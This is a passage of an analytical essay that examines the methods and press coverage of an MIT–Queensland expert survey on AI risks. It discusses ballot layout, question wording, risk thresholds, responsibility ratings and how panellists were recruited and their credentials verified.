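| Dangerous capabilities, business as usual | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| False information, business as usual | 12.8% | 10.4% |
| Dangerous capabilities, pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 9.3% |
| Any risk at the 10% line | 10% | 6.7% |
| Competitive dynamics, pragmatic mitigations | 7% | 2.7% |

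The pull toward the default can't have inflated the 21.5%, because that figure is already above the default. But without the pull, some of the 18 risks above 10% would fall below that line, and the finding that every risk stays above 5% might reflect little more than the ballot's layout. Panellists would also have had more faith in mitigations than their answers suggested. On this assumption, they expected mitigations to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost 13 percentage points, instead of the reported 9.5 or so.

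Expected severity would be distorted in a similar way. Splitting the points equally gives a score of exactly 3, so a pull towards equal splits would move all the risks towards the middle of the scale. The top five scores may be nearly identical because the panel saw little difference between those risks, or because the boxes led panellists to understate the differences they did see.

Some panellists clearly resisted the pull, such as one who rated discrimination by giving 70 points to substantial harm, 30 to severe harm and none to the other levels. But another noticed that mitigations had shifted the answers on overreliance by about five points, and asked how much of that shift came from a preference for round numbers.

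Saeri and colleagues say that all their data are public. An analyst could use the individual ballots to count how many people put 20 points in every box, and check whether this became rarer from round to round. The result would be only suggestive, because an equal split can be an honest way to express ignorance. To measure how much the layout of the boxes affects the answers, researchers have to ask about the same harm with different boxes. For instance, half the panel could see the catastrophic level split into one to ten million deaths and more than ten million. If those two boxes together received more points than the other half's single box, the difference would be due to the layout. The public data don't allow this comparison, because every panellist saw the same five levels.

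### How wording moves the answer

The best evidence that wording matters in surveys of this kind comes from AI Impacts, a project that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field. Its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, gave different respondents different versions of the question about human extinction, as Katja Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents who were asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity gave a median answer of 5%. The median was 10% among those asked how likely it is that this will happen because humans can't control advanced AI systems.

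Taken together, these answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than extinction by all routes combined. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. A plausible explanation is that the longer question described how extinction could happen, and people find an outcome easier to believe when they can picture it. A third version asked only about the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%, so the deadline did not appear to affect the answers.

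Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Computerworld reported that perceptions of risk varied with the question, but its figure for extinction or severe disempowerment, "about half", came from the top of that range.

The gap was far larger for questions about timing. Computerworld reports that respondents saw a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would do tasks better and more cheaply than humans. They saw a 50% chance that machines would be able to fully automate human occupations only by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so two descriptions of nearly the same achievement produced dates 69 years apart. The 2023 answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers expect now, but there is little reason to think that the phrasing of a question has since stopped affecting people's answers.

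The MIT–Queensland panellists all read the same wording, so nobody can tell how much a different wording would have changed their estimates. The risk definitions give some reason to suspect an effect. The definition of dangerous capabilities mentions "mass harm" twice, and the full name of weapons & cyberattacks includes the phrase. No other definition among the 24 uses it, and these two risks received the two highest chances of catastrophe. They may deserve those ratings, since weapons are more likely to kill people than biased hiring software is, but a description that mentions mass harm is not neutral. A fairer test would describe what the AI system can do and let the panellists estimate the harm.

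### Would a regulator tolerate a 10% risk?

In the press release, Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech and a co-author of the study, calls it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe in so many areas. He argues that people would consider risks that high intolerable in mature technologies such as nuclear power and aviation.

The paper makes the claim more cautiously in its discussion than in its conclusion. The discussion refers to "many" risk-governance frameworks under which a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable, and cites two, both US guidelines for dams. The conclusion uses "most" instead of "many", and MIT's results page uses "most established risk-governance frameworks". A heading in the press release describes AI's catastrophic risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

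Taken at face value, the figures far exceed those limits. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the US government's large dams, sees a growing case for action once a dam's estimated chance of failure passes 1 in 10,000 a year, so the AI figure is about 200 times higher. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same 1 in 10,000 a year as a benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core. Aircraft designers have to show that the chance of a failure destroying the plane is around one in a billion per hour of flight.

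However, each of these limits applies to one dam, one reactor or one type of failure on one aircraft, whereas the survey asked about all the AI in the world. The world has roughly 400 power reactors. If each were exactly at the 1-in-10,000 benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere within five years would be

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ = 18%

which is not far from the panel's 21.5%. Core damage is usually much less harmful than a million deaths (the accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody directly), so this doesn't make nuclear power as dangerous as the panel thinks AI is. It does show that a limit for one installation can't serve as a limit for a whole technology.

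The probabilities are also estimated in different ways. Engineers base the estimate for a dam on inspections, flood records and models of how the structure could fail, and other engineers can check each part. The AI figure is an average of opinions on a scale that puts $100 billion in lost wages and the death of millions in the same category. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a descriptive reference level and "not an objective threshold", and add that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. This is hard to reconcile with using the same 10% to decide what is intolerable.

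Thompson's argument can hold even if the figures are heavily discounted, though nobody has yet measured AI against a safety limit and found it 200 times over. Suppose that only one in a hundred of the points behind a 10% figure referred to a million deaths or more. The chance of such an event would then be 0.1% over five years, or at least 1,000 expected deaths from a single category of risk. A society that redesigns dams over far fewer expected deaths has good reason to pay for cheap precautions against AI, and to demand better estimates before it approves expensive ones.

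### What the news reports left out

NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, opened its report by calling AI's dangerous capabilities "the single biggest threat" likely to cause mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030. It correctly gave the 21.5% figure and mentioned financial losses as well as deaths. But it left out the assumption that nobody adds safeguards, and the drop to 12% if people make a modest effort. It also omitted the harms to rights and democracy, and the intervals. Without the intervals, readers can't tell that the half-point lead of dangerous capabilities over weapons & cyberattacks is meaningless. The report also calls competitive dynamics an "AI arms race", although the category includes commercial competition between companies.

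Other accounts make the figures sound more exact than the researchers do. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes the finding about the 18 risks as "precise". Airia, a company that sells AI software to businesses, calls the results the closest thing the field has to "a calibrated expert consensus" in its blog post *What 272 AI Experts Think You Should Be Worried About*. Saeri and colleagues do not claim that their severity figures are calibrated or represent a consensus.

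Some of these distortions came from the press release. It left out the footnote about the 10% level, and it warned against combining the risks but then included Thompson's remark about how many of them there were. A short, accurate version was possible: "Assuming no new safeguards, 120 specialists gave, on average, a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by late 2030."

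## What do ratings of vulnerability and responsibility tell us?

The MIT–Queensland panellists also rated who would suffer from each risk and who should deal with it, using two scales from 1 to 5. The vulnerability scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" vulnerable, and the responsibility scale from "not at all" to "primarily" responsible.

Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as a mix of exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. Sensitivity is how much harm the actor would suffer if the risk occurred. Responsibility had three parts: obligation (how far the actor should take the lead in addressing the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how much it causes or contributes to the harm).

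### Several questions, one number

Take a cloud company, which rents out computing power, and its responsibility for AI-assisted fraud. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two panellists judge it as follows:

| | Obligation | Capability | Causal influence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second panellist | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first panellist thinks the company could easily cut off fraudsters but has no duty to police its customers. The second thinks it ought to act but can't tell fraud from legitimate work on its servers. Both would answer 3 if they averaged the parts. Yet a law ordering the company to stop fraud would work if the first is right about its capability, whereas the company couldn't comply if the second is right. The definitions also give no rule for combining the parts, so a panellist with either view who went by the highest part would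 answer 5.

Vulnerability ratings have the same problem. One panellist objected to users' high vulnerability rating for AI security flaws, arguing that users would suffer from an attack but that developers and deployers are the ones exposed to it, although the study's definition of vulnerability covers suffering as well as exposure.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked about responsibility only as a whole, and that their category of infrastructure providers combines companies that supply computing power with companies that supply data. Panellists rated seven actors for each of more than eight risks, which already required an average of about 59 responsibility ratings each. Asking about the three parts of responsibility separately would have burdened them with about 177. But the researchers could have put the separate questions to a random fifth of the panel, which would have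 been enough to show which part explained the high ratings.

### Who is exposed and who should act

The table shows the seven kinds of actor and the typical median ratings:

| Actor | Who belongs to it | Typical medians |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developers | Makers of models with many uses | Vulnerability 3–4, responsibility 4–5 |
| Specialised developers | Makers of AI for one application or industry | Vulnerability 3–4 |
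| Deployers | Organisations that put AI into their own work or products | Responsibility moderate to high for many risks |
| Infrastructure providers | Suppliers of computing power, cloud services or data | Vulnerability 2 |
| Governance actors | Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Responsibility 4–5 |
| Users | People and organisations that use AI largely as supplied | Vulnerability 4–5, responsibility at most 3 |
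| Affected stakeholders | People whom AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly | Vulnerability 4–5, responsibility 2–3 |

The paper is inconsistent about the actors with mid-range responsibility ratings. Users' responsibility is "moderate" at most in the results section but moderate to high for many risks in the discussion. Infrastructure providers' responsibility is described within the discussion as both comparatively low and moderate to high for many risks. The paper is consistent in giving general-purpose developers and governance actors high ratings.

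The panellists also rated 14 sectors of the economy and judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. The paper's conclusion calls the information sector "information technology", which is misleading because the category covers publishing, film, broadcasting and telecommunications as well as data processing. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Farming and manufacturing, the arts, and hotels and restaurants mostly had medians of 2 or 3.

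A broad sector's rating can obscure very exposed organisations within it. The category with hotels and restaurants also includes civic and religious groups, and one panellist thought it deserved a much higher rating for cyberattacks. The panellist cited the 2022 attack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which compromised the data of more than 515,000 people, including people separated from their families by conflict. A charity that relied on its sector's rating could conclude that it has little to worry about.

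The low vulnerability rating for infrastructure providers also needs careful interpretation. The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) warns that states continue to target cloud systems and that the arrangements for finding and fixing weaknesses in them are inadequate. This is consistent with the panel's ratings, which were low except for cyberattacks, AI security flaws, dangerous capabilities and environmental harm. But a cloud company can survive an outage that shuts down hundreds of its customers, so its own vulnerability is a poor guide to how much society should spend on protecting it.

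### Is there a responsibility gap?

MIT's results page describes the contrast between users and developers as "a responsibility gap". Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panellist and co-founder of an AI governance company, told TechTarget that one of the study's biggest takeaways was the consensus that the most vulnerable groups were also the least responsible.

The contrast is not alarming in itself. Airline passengers are more vulnerable to a crash than the engineers who designed the plane, but the engineers should still be the ones responsible for making it safe. Saeri and colleagues make this point themselves, but they worry that AI lacks, or has only recently gained, the mandatory standards, liability and enforcement that make aviation engineers careful. The ratings are not evidence for or against this claim about the law. They do suggest that developers already have some reason to be careful,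 since the panel considered them moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

MIT's page goes further, saying that "experts point to" three implications, one of which is that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. Some panellists did argue for regulation in their comments, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they didn't ask which measures would work. The implications may well be right, but they are the researchers' inferences, not results of the vote.

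### What counts as consensus

The paper gives three versions of its rule for when panellists agreed. All three require at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median. The chart captions give only this condition. The methods section also requires more than 60% of answers to fall on the median itself, while the supplement requires more than 50%.

The choice affects the results. Here are two invented sets of answers:

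| Share answering 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | Median | Captions | Supplement | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 8 / 37 / 55% | 5 | Consensus | Consensus | No consensus |
| 4 / 26 / 40 / 26 / 4% | 3 | Consensus | No consensus | No consensus |

Saeri and colleagues report that agreement was strongest at the extremes. Of the actor–risk pairs with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule may explain part of this difference. Because 5 is the highest answer, the median can be 5 only if more than half the panellists answered 5, so the supplement's extra condition always holds for these pairs. The median can be 3 even when only a small share of panellists answered 3.

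If the researchers used the captions' version, the rule had the opposite effect, because three of the five possible answers are within one point of 3 but only two are within one point of 5. Agreement at the top of the scale would then be more impressive than the percentages suggest. Anyone with the public data could count the pairs under all three versions.

The top of the scale also hides disagreement. Someone who thinks fraud will cost users a few hundred dollars each and someone who thinks it will ruin millions of them may both answer 5.

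The caption of MIT's interactive chart is also confusing, because it equates longer bars with "stronger expert agreement". In the paper's version, the length of a bar shows the median rating, so a bar can be long even if many panellists disagreed with that rating.

### Disagreements about facts, values and words

According to Saeri and colleagues, disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve it. They consider disagreement about responsibility largely normative, meaning it concerns what people ought to do. Their example is whether infrastructure providers should be held responsible for harm that arises when many AI systems interact. More data wouldn't settle this, because the answer depends on how much blame belongs to a distant cause and where the law should place liability.

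The distinction between facts and values is useful, but the two scales don't match it exactly. Capability and causal influence, two of the three parts of responsibility, are matters of fact. One panellist thought the rest of the panel misunderstood how much developers of general-purpose models can technically do to stop AI from polluting the flow of information. Researchers could test how much developers can do by trying out safeguards. Because panellists gave one rating for all three parts, nobody can tell how much of their disagreement was about values.

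Some disagreement about vulnerability was about what the word means, so panellists could agree on every fact about regulators and still give different ratings. One panellist wrote of governance failure that regulators who fail to regulate have done their jobs badly but haven't suffered any harm. Another argued that the race between AI companies makes regulators highly vulnerable, because political pressure can change their priorities.

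Expertise arguably helps with the normative part, because people can't have a duty to do something they are unable to do, and specialists know what each actor can do. Specialists can also foresee the effects of assigning a duty. If a law made cloud companies liable for all fraud on their servers, a specialist could predict that the companies would start reading their customers' data. Some panellists also work on ethics or law and may have heard objections that a newcomer would miss.

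Another answer is that experts have no special authority over who ought to bear a cost. An engineer can establish that a stronger beam would have prevented a collapse and that the builder could have afforded it. But everyone who has to live with the arrangement should have a say in whether the builder, the owner or the taxpayer pays for stronger beams. I think this is right, and that readers should treat the panel's ratings as evidence about who is able to act, but judge for themselves its arguments about who ought to.

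Researchers can learn more from experts by asking about specific measures. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts judged how effective and technically feasible 27 measures were. The experts rated three highest: sharing reports of safety incidents and security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed with these in all four areas of risk. Their answers are still opinions, but researchers could check them against trials and incident records.

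### Should the designer or the user answer for harm?

In their written comments, the panellists argued about whether responsibility belongs upstream, with the companies that build AI, or downstream, with those who use it. The argument for upstream responsibility is that developers choose a model's design, training data and default settings, which affect everyone who uses it, so one change by the developer can prevent more harm than separate precautions by millions of users. The argument also assumes that whoever is best placed to prevent a harm has the greatest moral duty to do so. One panellist compared AI with social media, where users share false stories but the platforms are "the best point of intervention".

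One panellist rating unfair discrimination concluded that users should bear more responsibility than developers of general-purpose AI, and compared AI to a knife. If the law held manufacturers more responsible than users for knife crime, the panellist argued, manufacturers would eventually make only blunt, useless knives, and determined attackers would switch to clubs. The panellist added that nobody can trace a case of discrimination back to a particular choice of data or training.

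Developers can often reduce bias without making a model worse at its job. Some other safeguards do make a product less useful. For example, a model that refuses every question about chemistry is no help to a chemist.

Whether attackers without AI would switch to other methods depends on the harm. A fraudster can hire people to make the phone calls, but someone who could build a biological weapon only with a model's help may have no substitute.

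The panellist is right about tracing, but that proves less than they want it to. A tester can give a hiring system pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and see whether the scores differ. If they do, the developer can retrain or withdraw the system without knowing which data caused the problem.

The comparison also fits discrimination badly, because an employer may reject applicants unfairly without realising it, whereas someone who stabs a person knows what they are doing. A knife maker has no control after the sale, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. The comparison works better for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

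The weakest part of the upstream case is its moral premise. A panellist rating job losses pointed out that makers of solar cells contribute to unemployment among coal miners, but people don't expect them to look after the miners. The panellist thought that duty falls on mine owners, unions or governments. So causing a harm, even one a company could have prevented by not selling its product, isn't always enough to create a duty.

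The premise about control isn't always true either. On privacy, a panellist with experience of deploying AI argued that the deployer decides which data to collect, how long to keep them and which model to use. Another noted that firms such as OpenAI and Google both develop and deploy models. As deployers they can, for example, restrict access for vulnerable people, which is much harder for a company that only develops a model. If panellists had these firms in mind, they may have credited all developers with powers that only some have.

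The two sides may also have answered different questions. The survey asked who is responsible for addressing a risk, while the knife argument is mostly about who deserves the blame. The attacker deserves the blame for a stabbing, yet a shop that refuses to sell knives to children may do more to prevent the next one. A panellist rating fraud made a similar point about regulators, writing that calling them responsible for AI risks is like calling judges responsible for crimes. The panellist thought a regulator's job is to make someone else deal with the risk.

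Panellists did not have to choose between these positions, because they could rate all seven actors "primarily responsible". On the severity ballot, by contrast, giving more points to one level left fewer for the others. High ratings for both developers and governments therefore don't show how to divide the work or the cost between them. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, none of them may take it.

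### The case of AI welfare

One of the 24 risks concerned the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as suffering. The researchers collected ratings for it but left them out of the main charts because the panellists interpreted the questions differently.

None of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale included harm to an AI system. Panellists were instructed to use the descriptions for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". The vulnerability question was even harder to answer, because all seven actors listed were people or human institutions, not the AI systems that might be harmed.

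One panellist rated only general-purpose developers as vulnerable, reasoning that they would be responsible for having created conscious beings. Another distinguished the danger that people mistreat AI systems that can suffer from the danger that people make harmful decisions because they wrongly believe AI systems can suffer. Panellists also disagreed about which of these harms they were assigning responsibility for, so an average of their ratings doesn't show who is responsible for either one.

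Saeri and colleagues warn that the low ratings for AI welfare don't mean the risk is unimportant. But they include it in their headline finding that all 24 risks carry at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations. Limiting the claim to the other 23 would have been more consistent.

The problem is obvious for AI welfare because the survey had no category for the victim. Similar misunderstandings could have affected the ratings of other risks less noticeably. On discrimination, for example, one panellist asked for an extra category for people refused a loan by a bank's AI, although "affected stakeholder" already covered them. If other panellists made the same mistake, some of the ratings for users were really about loan applicants.

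### Does it matter who was on the panel?

Of the 227 panellists who named a type of employer, 9 worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and 12 worked in government. The panel held these two groups most responsible, and together they made up about 9% of the 227. Universities and other research organisations employed 69%.

Researchers lose nothing by assigning a duty to companies and governments, and some study or advocate regulation for a living. Company employees have an interest in blaming users, although some may prefer their employers to take responsibility and so keep control over safety decisions. These motives don't show that the panel was wrong, and they don't weaken the arguments for holding developers responsible. Most people outside the panel might also hold developers responsible.

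The shortage of company staff probably matters more for the factual part of the ratings. People who train the largest models know which safeguards their employers have tried and what these cost, and much of that information isn't public. Comparing their answers with everyone else's wouldn't help much, because only about three of the nine rated any given risk if they claimed expertise at the average rate.

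For the normative part, the more serious omission is that nobody took part as a member of the public. The survey recruited specialists in AI risk, which the severity ratings required, but a call-centre worker or a rejected loan applicant is just as entitled to a view on who should be held responsible for AI's mistakes. A separate survey could give members of the public the experts' findings on what each actor is able to do, then ask them who ought to do it.

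## Who counts as an expert, and can the credentials be checked?

Saeri and colleagues defined experts as people with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" on the harms of AI. No licence, exam or register exists for judging AI risk, so survey organisers have to set their own criteria. They usually recruit from lists of published authors, by invitation and referral, or through a form that anyone can use to volunteer.

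### Three ways to find experts

AI Impacts draws its survey samples from lists of paper authors. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth survey, which ran in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. This method is the easiest for an outsider to check because the papers are public and the selection rule is mechanical. Anyone could rebuild the list and see whether the organisers had left out people they disagreed with.

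Even so, the list contained many mistakes. Because the rule was clear, AI Impacts could identify people who didn't meet it and had been invited in error. It removed almost a quarter of the 2,052 respondents, leaving 1,580.

A published paper is also limited evidence of expertise on AI risk. Someone who has published on image compression has shown skill in machine learning but may know nothing about bioweapons or labour markets. And the list misses people who don't publish. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

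Invitation and referral can reach such people, along with civil servants and corporate risk managers. If the organisers publish the panellists' names, outsiders can look up each one, but they cannot tell whom the organisers considered and passed over. Referral can also skew a panel's views, because people tend to nominate colleagues they know and respect, who often share their worries. A panel that grows from twenty alarmed researchers will probably be more alarmed than one that grows from twenty sceptics, even if everyone on both panels is well qualified.

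Open self-nomination reaches competent people the organisers have never heard of, such as a bank's compliance officer who has spent years testing lending software. It also gives outsiders the least to verify, because the evidence of expertise comes from the applicants themselves. Its value depends almost entirely on how the organisers handle the forms they receive.

### Recruiting the MIT–Queensland panel

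The MIT–Queensland study combined these methods. The team emailed people from its database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It also let people nominate themselves through a public form and approached others through professional networks. It could track only the first two channels. It invited 826 people through them, and 163 (20%) completed the survey.

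It isn't clear how many panellists came through the form and the networks. If "completed" means answering at least the first round, these channels supplied 109 of the 272 panellists, or 40%. If it means finishing all three rounds, they supplied 51 of the 214 people who did, or 24%. The paper doesn't report the ratings by channel, although a simple comparison would have shown whether volunteers were more worried than invited panellists.

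To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at AI labs, safety organisations, government AI agencies and think tanks, and university posts focused on AI risk. Contributions could be peer-reviewed papers, policy documents or widely read preprints. Nearly everyone (269 people) met the first condition, and 231 met the second. Forty-one people qualified through their job alone and only three through their publications alone.

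A reader can find three papers in a few minutes but may not be able to confirm what someone did at a consultancy between 2022 and 2024. The rule also sets a low bar, since two years at a think tank count as much as twenty years in a laboratory. It qualifies people for the whole panel rather than for a particular risk, so it would allow a specialist in biased hiring software to rate the risks from weapons.

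Saeri and colleagues applied the criteria through screening questions at the start of the survey. They don't mention comparing the answers with CVs, publication records or employers' websites. They may have done some of this informally, particularly for people they had identified themselves, but they don't report how many credentials, if any, they checked.

The published names partly make up for this. The paper has 188 authors. Five form the core research team, and many of the others served on the panel, according to the paper. It also thanks 54 more participants by name. Even if all 183 other authors were panellists, that would make 237 names, leaving at least 35 of the 272 panellists unnamed. Readers can look up a large part of the panel, but they can't match anyone to a rating.

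About 40 of the authors are harder to look up because they give their affiliation as "Independent". They may be self-employed or have an employer they can't speak for. MIT's results page names the panel's best-known institutions, including Harvard, Oxford, Stanford, Tsinghua and the Korean and British AI safety institutes, but doesn't give the number of panellists from each. Most authors also list an ORCID number, which distinguishes researchers with similar names but doesn't confirm a qualification, because anyone can register for one.

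Names also let readers check for conflicts of interest. Two authors outside the core team work for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study and reviewed its design. A table of anonymous job types would have hidden this connection. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected or analysed the data, and there is no reason to think two people could have shifted the averages much.

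### Who chooses to answer

Four in five of the people invited through the tracked channels didn't complete the survey, and their views could change the results considerably. Suppose the 163 who took part gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, like the panel as a whole, and the other 663 would have said 10% (an invented figure). The average for everyone invited would then be

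0.197 × 21.5% + 0.803 × 10% = 12.3%

If the 663 non-participants agreed with the participants, the average would stay at 21.5%, but the ratings can't show whether they did. A one-question follow-up email to some of the people who hadn't replied would have given at least a rough answer.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. They also suspect a second selection effect within the panel, because people may be unusually worried about the risks they specialise in. This seems plausible to me, since people who think engineered pandemics pose little danger are unlikely to spend years studying them. However, years of study may also have made specialists worried, in which case their concern is partly evidence about the risk.

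Some experts decline surveys because they object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If sceptics often decline for this reason, the results will overstate how worried researchers are.

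AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods answers a narrower version of this objection, about people who start the survey and quit. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page. AI Impacts also worked out a worst case, in which the missing 5% were the least worried people and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the second question on extinction. The true medians would then be the answers at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the sample, which are both still 5%.

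This is a good answer about people who quit, but it doesn't cover the far larger group who never start. The same worst-case calculation for the fourth survey, with its 10% response rate, would put the true median below every answer in the sample. That extreme is absurd, but it means the organisers need other evidence that the people who replied are typical. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared how readily different groups of researchers took part. They could do this because an author list gives organisers some information about the people who didn't reply. Organisers of an open form have no list of the people who saw it and didn't fill it in.

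Press surveys often give readers even less information about the respondents. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says that participants had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints. About 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. The report doesn't say how Cybernews found them, how many people declined, or whether anyone checked the participants' papers.

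In that survey, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Even if the 103 respondents had been a random sample, the 39.2% figure could easily be nine percentage points too high or too low. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than 40% gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Playtech rightly warns that the survey does not represent a consensus of the field.

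Comparing surveys with different kinds of respondents could in principle reveal self-selection, but the questions rarely match. According to RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of AI researchers in a University College London survey said they were most worried about a threat to human existence, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). Those researchers answered an open question, while the MIT–Queensland panellists, 21.6% of whom named dangerous capabilities as a top concern, chose up to three risks from a list, so the two results don't show that one group is more alarmed than the other.

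The London and Cybernews surveys are a little closer on the pace of development. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten of the London respondents said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. This suggests that the 103 people Cybernews reached aren't alone in wanting more caution, although opposing maximum speed is a weaker position than wanting a slowdown.

### False claims and machine-written answers

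People sometimes lie about who they are in online forms, especially when lying earns them money. In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) ran four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. A substantial number of participants misreported details such as their demographic group or the products they owned once they could tell what a study required.

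Their most useful finding is that impostors can dominate a study even when most people are honest. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 people see a screening form and 3% of those who don't qualify claim that they do:

| Genuine experts among 1,000 | Impostors admitted | Impostors as a share of everyone admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | 3% |
| 100 | 27 | 21% |
| 20 | 29 | 60% |

Screening questions become less reliable as the expertise gets rarer, so it is much safer to put them to people the organisers have already selected than to the general public.

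In *Fraud in Online Surveys*, Bell and Gift (2023) estimated that about 82% of an online sample of people who said they had served in the US Army had misrepresented their credentials. Commercial panels pay people to take surveys, which attracts people who will lie to qualify.

These results don't apply directly to a panel of professionals, and nothing published about the MIT–Queensland study suggests that anyone lied to join it. The team selected many of the people it invited, and completing three long questionnaires would be a lot of work for an impostor. The prospect of co-authorship may tempt some people to exaggerate their credentials, but being listed as a co-author also lets colleagues see their names. These checks were weaker for panellists who were unnamed or joined through the open form.

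Language models have made long questionnaires a weaker obstacle. The political scientist Sean Westwood (PNAS, 2025) built a program that takes surveys on its own. He gave it a made-up person's age, education and other characteristics, and it answered consistently with them while imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. In 6,000 trials it passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have flipped the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

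Westwood showed what a program can do but did not measure how often people use one. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) tried to measure use by paying Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see who pasted text in, and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The task suits language models unusually well, so the share may be lower for other work, but the models have improved greatly since then.

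A real professor who lets a model write the reasons for her ratings is probably a bigger worry for expert panels than a program posing as a professor, and checking her identity wouldn't reveal it. If twenty panellists did this, the next round's feedback could contain twenty versions of one model's argument, and other panellists might mistake them for independent agreement. Organisers could ask panellists whether they used a model, and for what. Some would lie, but an honest expert has little reason to hide that she used one to tidy up her English.

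### Do better credentials mean better answers?

Even genuine credentials may be weak evidence of accuracy. Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked groups of experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on a set of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed about who would do best, and their rankings tended to follow qualifications and experience, but those rankings predicted actual performance poorly.

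The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran a larger test, published in 2018. They paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under different incentives, and asked 208 academics to forecast the number of key presses under 15 of those incentives. An academic's rank, citations, field and experience with this kind of experiment didn't predict accuracy. As a group, the academics forecast the number of key presses better than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by how much effort each would produce.

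Credentials may help to decide who gets onto a panel but be nearly useless for ranking the people already on it. This makes sense statistically, because everyone in a group of specialists has passed roughly the same threshold, and the remaining differences in status may reflect age, ambition or a famous employer. This supports having an entry rule like the MIT–Queensland study's. It also means that having members from Harvard or Oxford should add little to a panel's weight.

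Neither study asked about anything like an AI catastrophe. The academics were predicting a kind of experiment that economists had run many times, so they had relevant results to draw on. Expertise could matter less for AI risk because experts have so few relevant results to learn from, or it could matter more because laypeople don't understand the systems at all. Organisers can learn more by testing panellists on questions with known answers than by asking for more credentials.

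### Checking a person without naming them

Organisers can verify experts' credentials without publishing their names. The easiest way is to check each panellist against a staff page or publication list, store the identities separately from the answers, and publish how many people they checked. If that is too much work, they can check a random sample. Suppose they check 40 panellists and find no false claims. If 7.2% of a large panel were impostors, the chance of finding none among 40 would be 0.928⁴⁰, or about 5%, so the organisers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of the panel were impostors. The check would take perhaps two days, and an outside auditor could do it if readers might not trust the organisers.

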